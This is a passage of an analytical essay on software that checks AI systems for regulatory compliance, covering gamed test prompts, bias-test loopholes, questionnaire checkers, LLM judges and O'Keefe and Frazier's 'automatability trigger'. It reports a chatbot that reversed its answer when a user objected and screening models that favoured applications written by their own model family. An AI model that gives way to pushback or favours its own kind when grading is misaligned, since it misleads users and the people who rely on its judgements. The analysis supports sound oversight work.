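Once a company knows what the software measures, it can raise its score without improving the product. If the software tests a chatbot with 200 hostile prompts, engineers who have those prompts can train the chatbot to resist them and little else. A regulator or auditor could prevent this by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly.

A less obvious loophole is that a company can pass Paul and Nandy's bias test by asking fewer questions, unless the rule sets a minimum number. A chatbot passes the test if the software finds no statistically significant difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot adds a disclaimer to 40% of its answers to older users and 30% of its answers to younger ones. The test would detect that gap with 500 answers per group, but probably not with 50, because a gap of 20 answers against 15 could easily be chance.

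*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that tell companies which parts of the Act apply to them. Most work by questionnaire, and the researchers saw none that checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. The simplest way for a company to get a good result is therefore to describe its system favourably, and it can reword its answers if it doesn't like the result. Only four or five of the tools covered each of the detailed duties on matters such as data, logs and human oversight, so a report could also leave out most of the work the company has to do.

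One of these tools, a chatbot, told a user that a system was prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was correct, but the chatbot might also have changed its answer in response to a bad argument. This weakness looks fixable, because the best assistants scored almost the same when Virgolin and colleagues challenged every answer in a second round of their contest.

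Judges can also share the faults of the systems they grade. If a chatbot and its judge learned the same wrong deadline for appealing against a loan refusal, the judge will pass the wrong answer every time. Dussert cites research in which models that screened job applications favoured those written by a model from their own family. Dussert's four judges showed no such preference, perhaps because they had to answer a fixed list of questions. Using a judge from another developer should help, but models from different developers learn from much of the same text. A company can give the judge the official deadline to check answers against, or mix deliberately wrong answers in with the real ones and count how many the judge catches.

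### Should rules wait until AI can do the work?

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose that some AI rules should take effect only once AI can do the compliance work reliably and cheaply, a condition they call an "automatability trigger". One of them generally favours regulation and the other generally opposes it, and they present the trigger as a possible compromise. Supporters of a rule would agree to wait, and opponents would agree in advance that it will apply once the trigger is met.

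Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and could greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Experts currently have to test for this largely by hand, which a large company can afford but a small one may not. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce decided that a tool existed that:

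- could tell whether the law covers a model;
- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per test;
- produced a summary that people could easily check.

All the numbers are placeholders. The Secretary would have wide discretion. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in the clause forces a decision, though they say lawmakers could add a provision to force one. Without it, an administration that disliked the law could leave it dormant for years without repealing it.

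Even a willing Secretary might struggle to show that a tool qualified. By the 3/*p* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models would require testing it on about 300 of them, all correctly identified. There probably aren't 300 such models, and creating them for the test would be a bad idea. A looser limit of 10% would still require about 30.

AI could also become dangerous before it can automate compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with a model's general ability. That may be true of some catastrophic risks, but not of discrimination in hiring, where a crude scoring program can do plenty of harm. Even with pathogens, a model might become able to help an amateur well before anyone has a $10,000 test for that ability.

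O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to encourage developers to build compliance tools, because it would create a market for them. A start-up might well respond that way. The large AI companies are among the best placed to build such a tool, but by building it they would also hasten a law that restricts their own exports.

A final date would limit the damage from delay. The law could take effect when a suitable tool appeared or after three years, whichever came first. European lawmakers chose fixed dates when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Nobody knows whether the tools will be ready by a final date, which is the problem O'Keefe and Frazier wanted to avoid, but the date would matter only if the trigger had not already put the law into effect.

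### Private regulators with their own software

An earlier proposal would have a new industry develop such tools. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) suggests that governments set the results they want, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies would have to buy one of these regulators' services. Hadfield and Clark expect the regulators to compete partly by inventing better technology. A private regulator of banks, for example, could require regular automated sampling of their transactions and tests of their AI systems.

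Licensing private regulators would bring in money and technical skill that public agencies such as New York's DCWP lack. But it would also let companies choose a lenient regulator, much as they can now choose a lenient auditor. The government would need to measure the results itself, because otherwise it would have to rely on the regulators' software to show that the software worked. It would also need to withdraw licences from regulators that fell short.

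### Who is responsible when the software is wrong?

Suppose a lender's compliance tool passes a chatbot that gives older applicants worse advice. The lender might blame the tool's seller, and the seller might blame the lender for describing the chatbot wrongly. Most of the questionnaire tools that Tao and colleagues examined carried a disclaimer, and many of the tools advised users to consult a professional. The researchers warn of a "false sense of compliance", in which a company stops looking for problems because it read in a report that there were none.

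Under the AI Act, the duties remain with the vendor and the employer or lender, whatever software they use. O'Keefe and Frazier would shift some of that burden by rewarding companies that properly use an approved tool. Regulators might inspect these companies less often, or presume that they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. The strongest version of the proposal would stop people from suing them for negligence.

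A company that misled or manipulated the tool would lose this protection, but honest mistakes are a harder case. If an engineer leaves a document collection out of the description by mistake, the tool will pass a system it never fully examined. The applicant who received bad advice would then have to prove the omission, although the company holds the evidence. Less frequent inspections would be a safer reward than immunity from lawsuits, because the inspector could still return after a complaint. For either reward, the company could be required to keep a record of all the information it gave the tool, signed by a named employee who had checked it.
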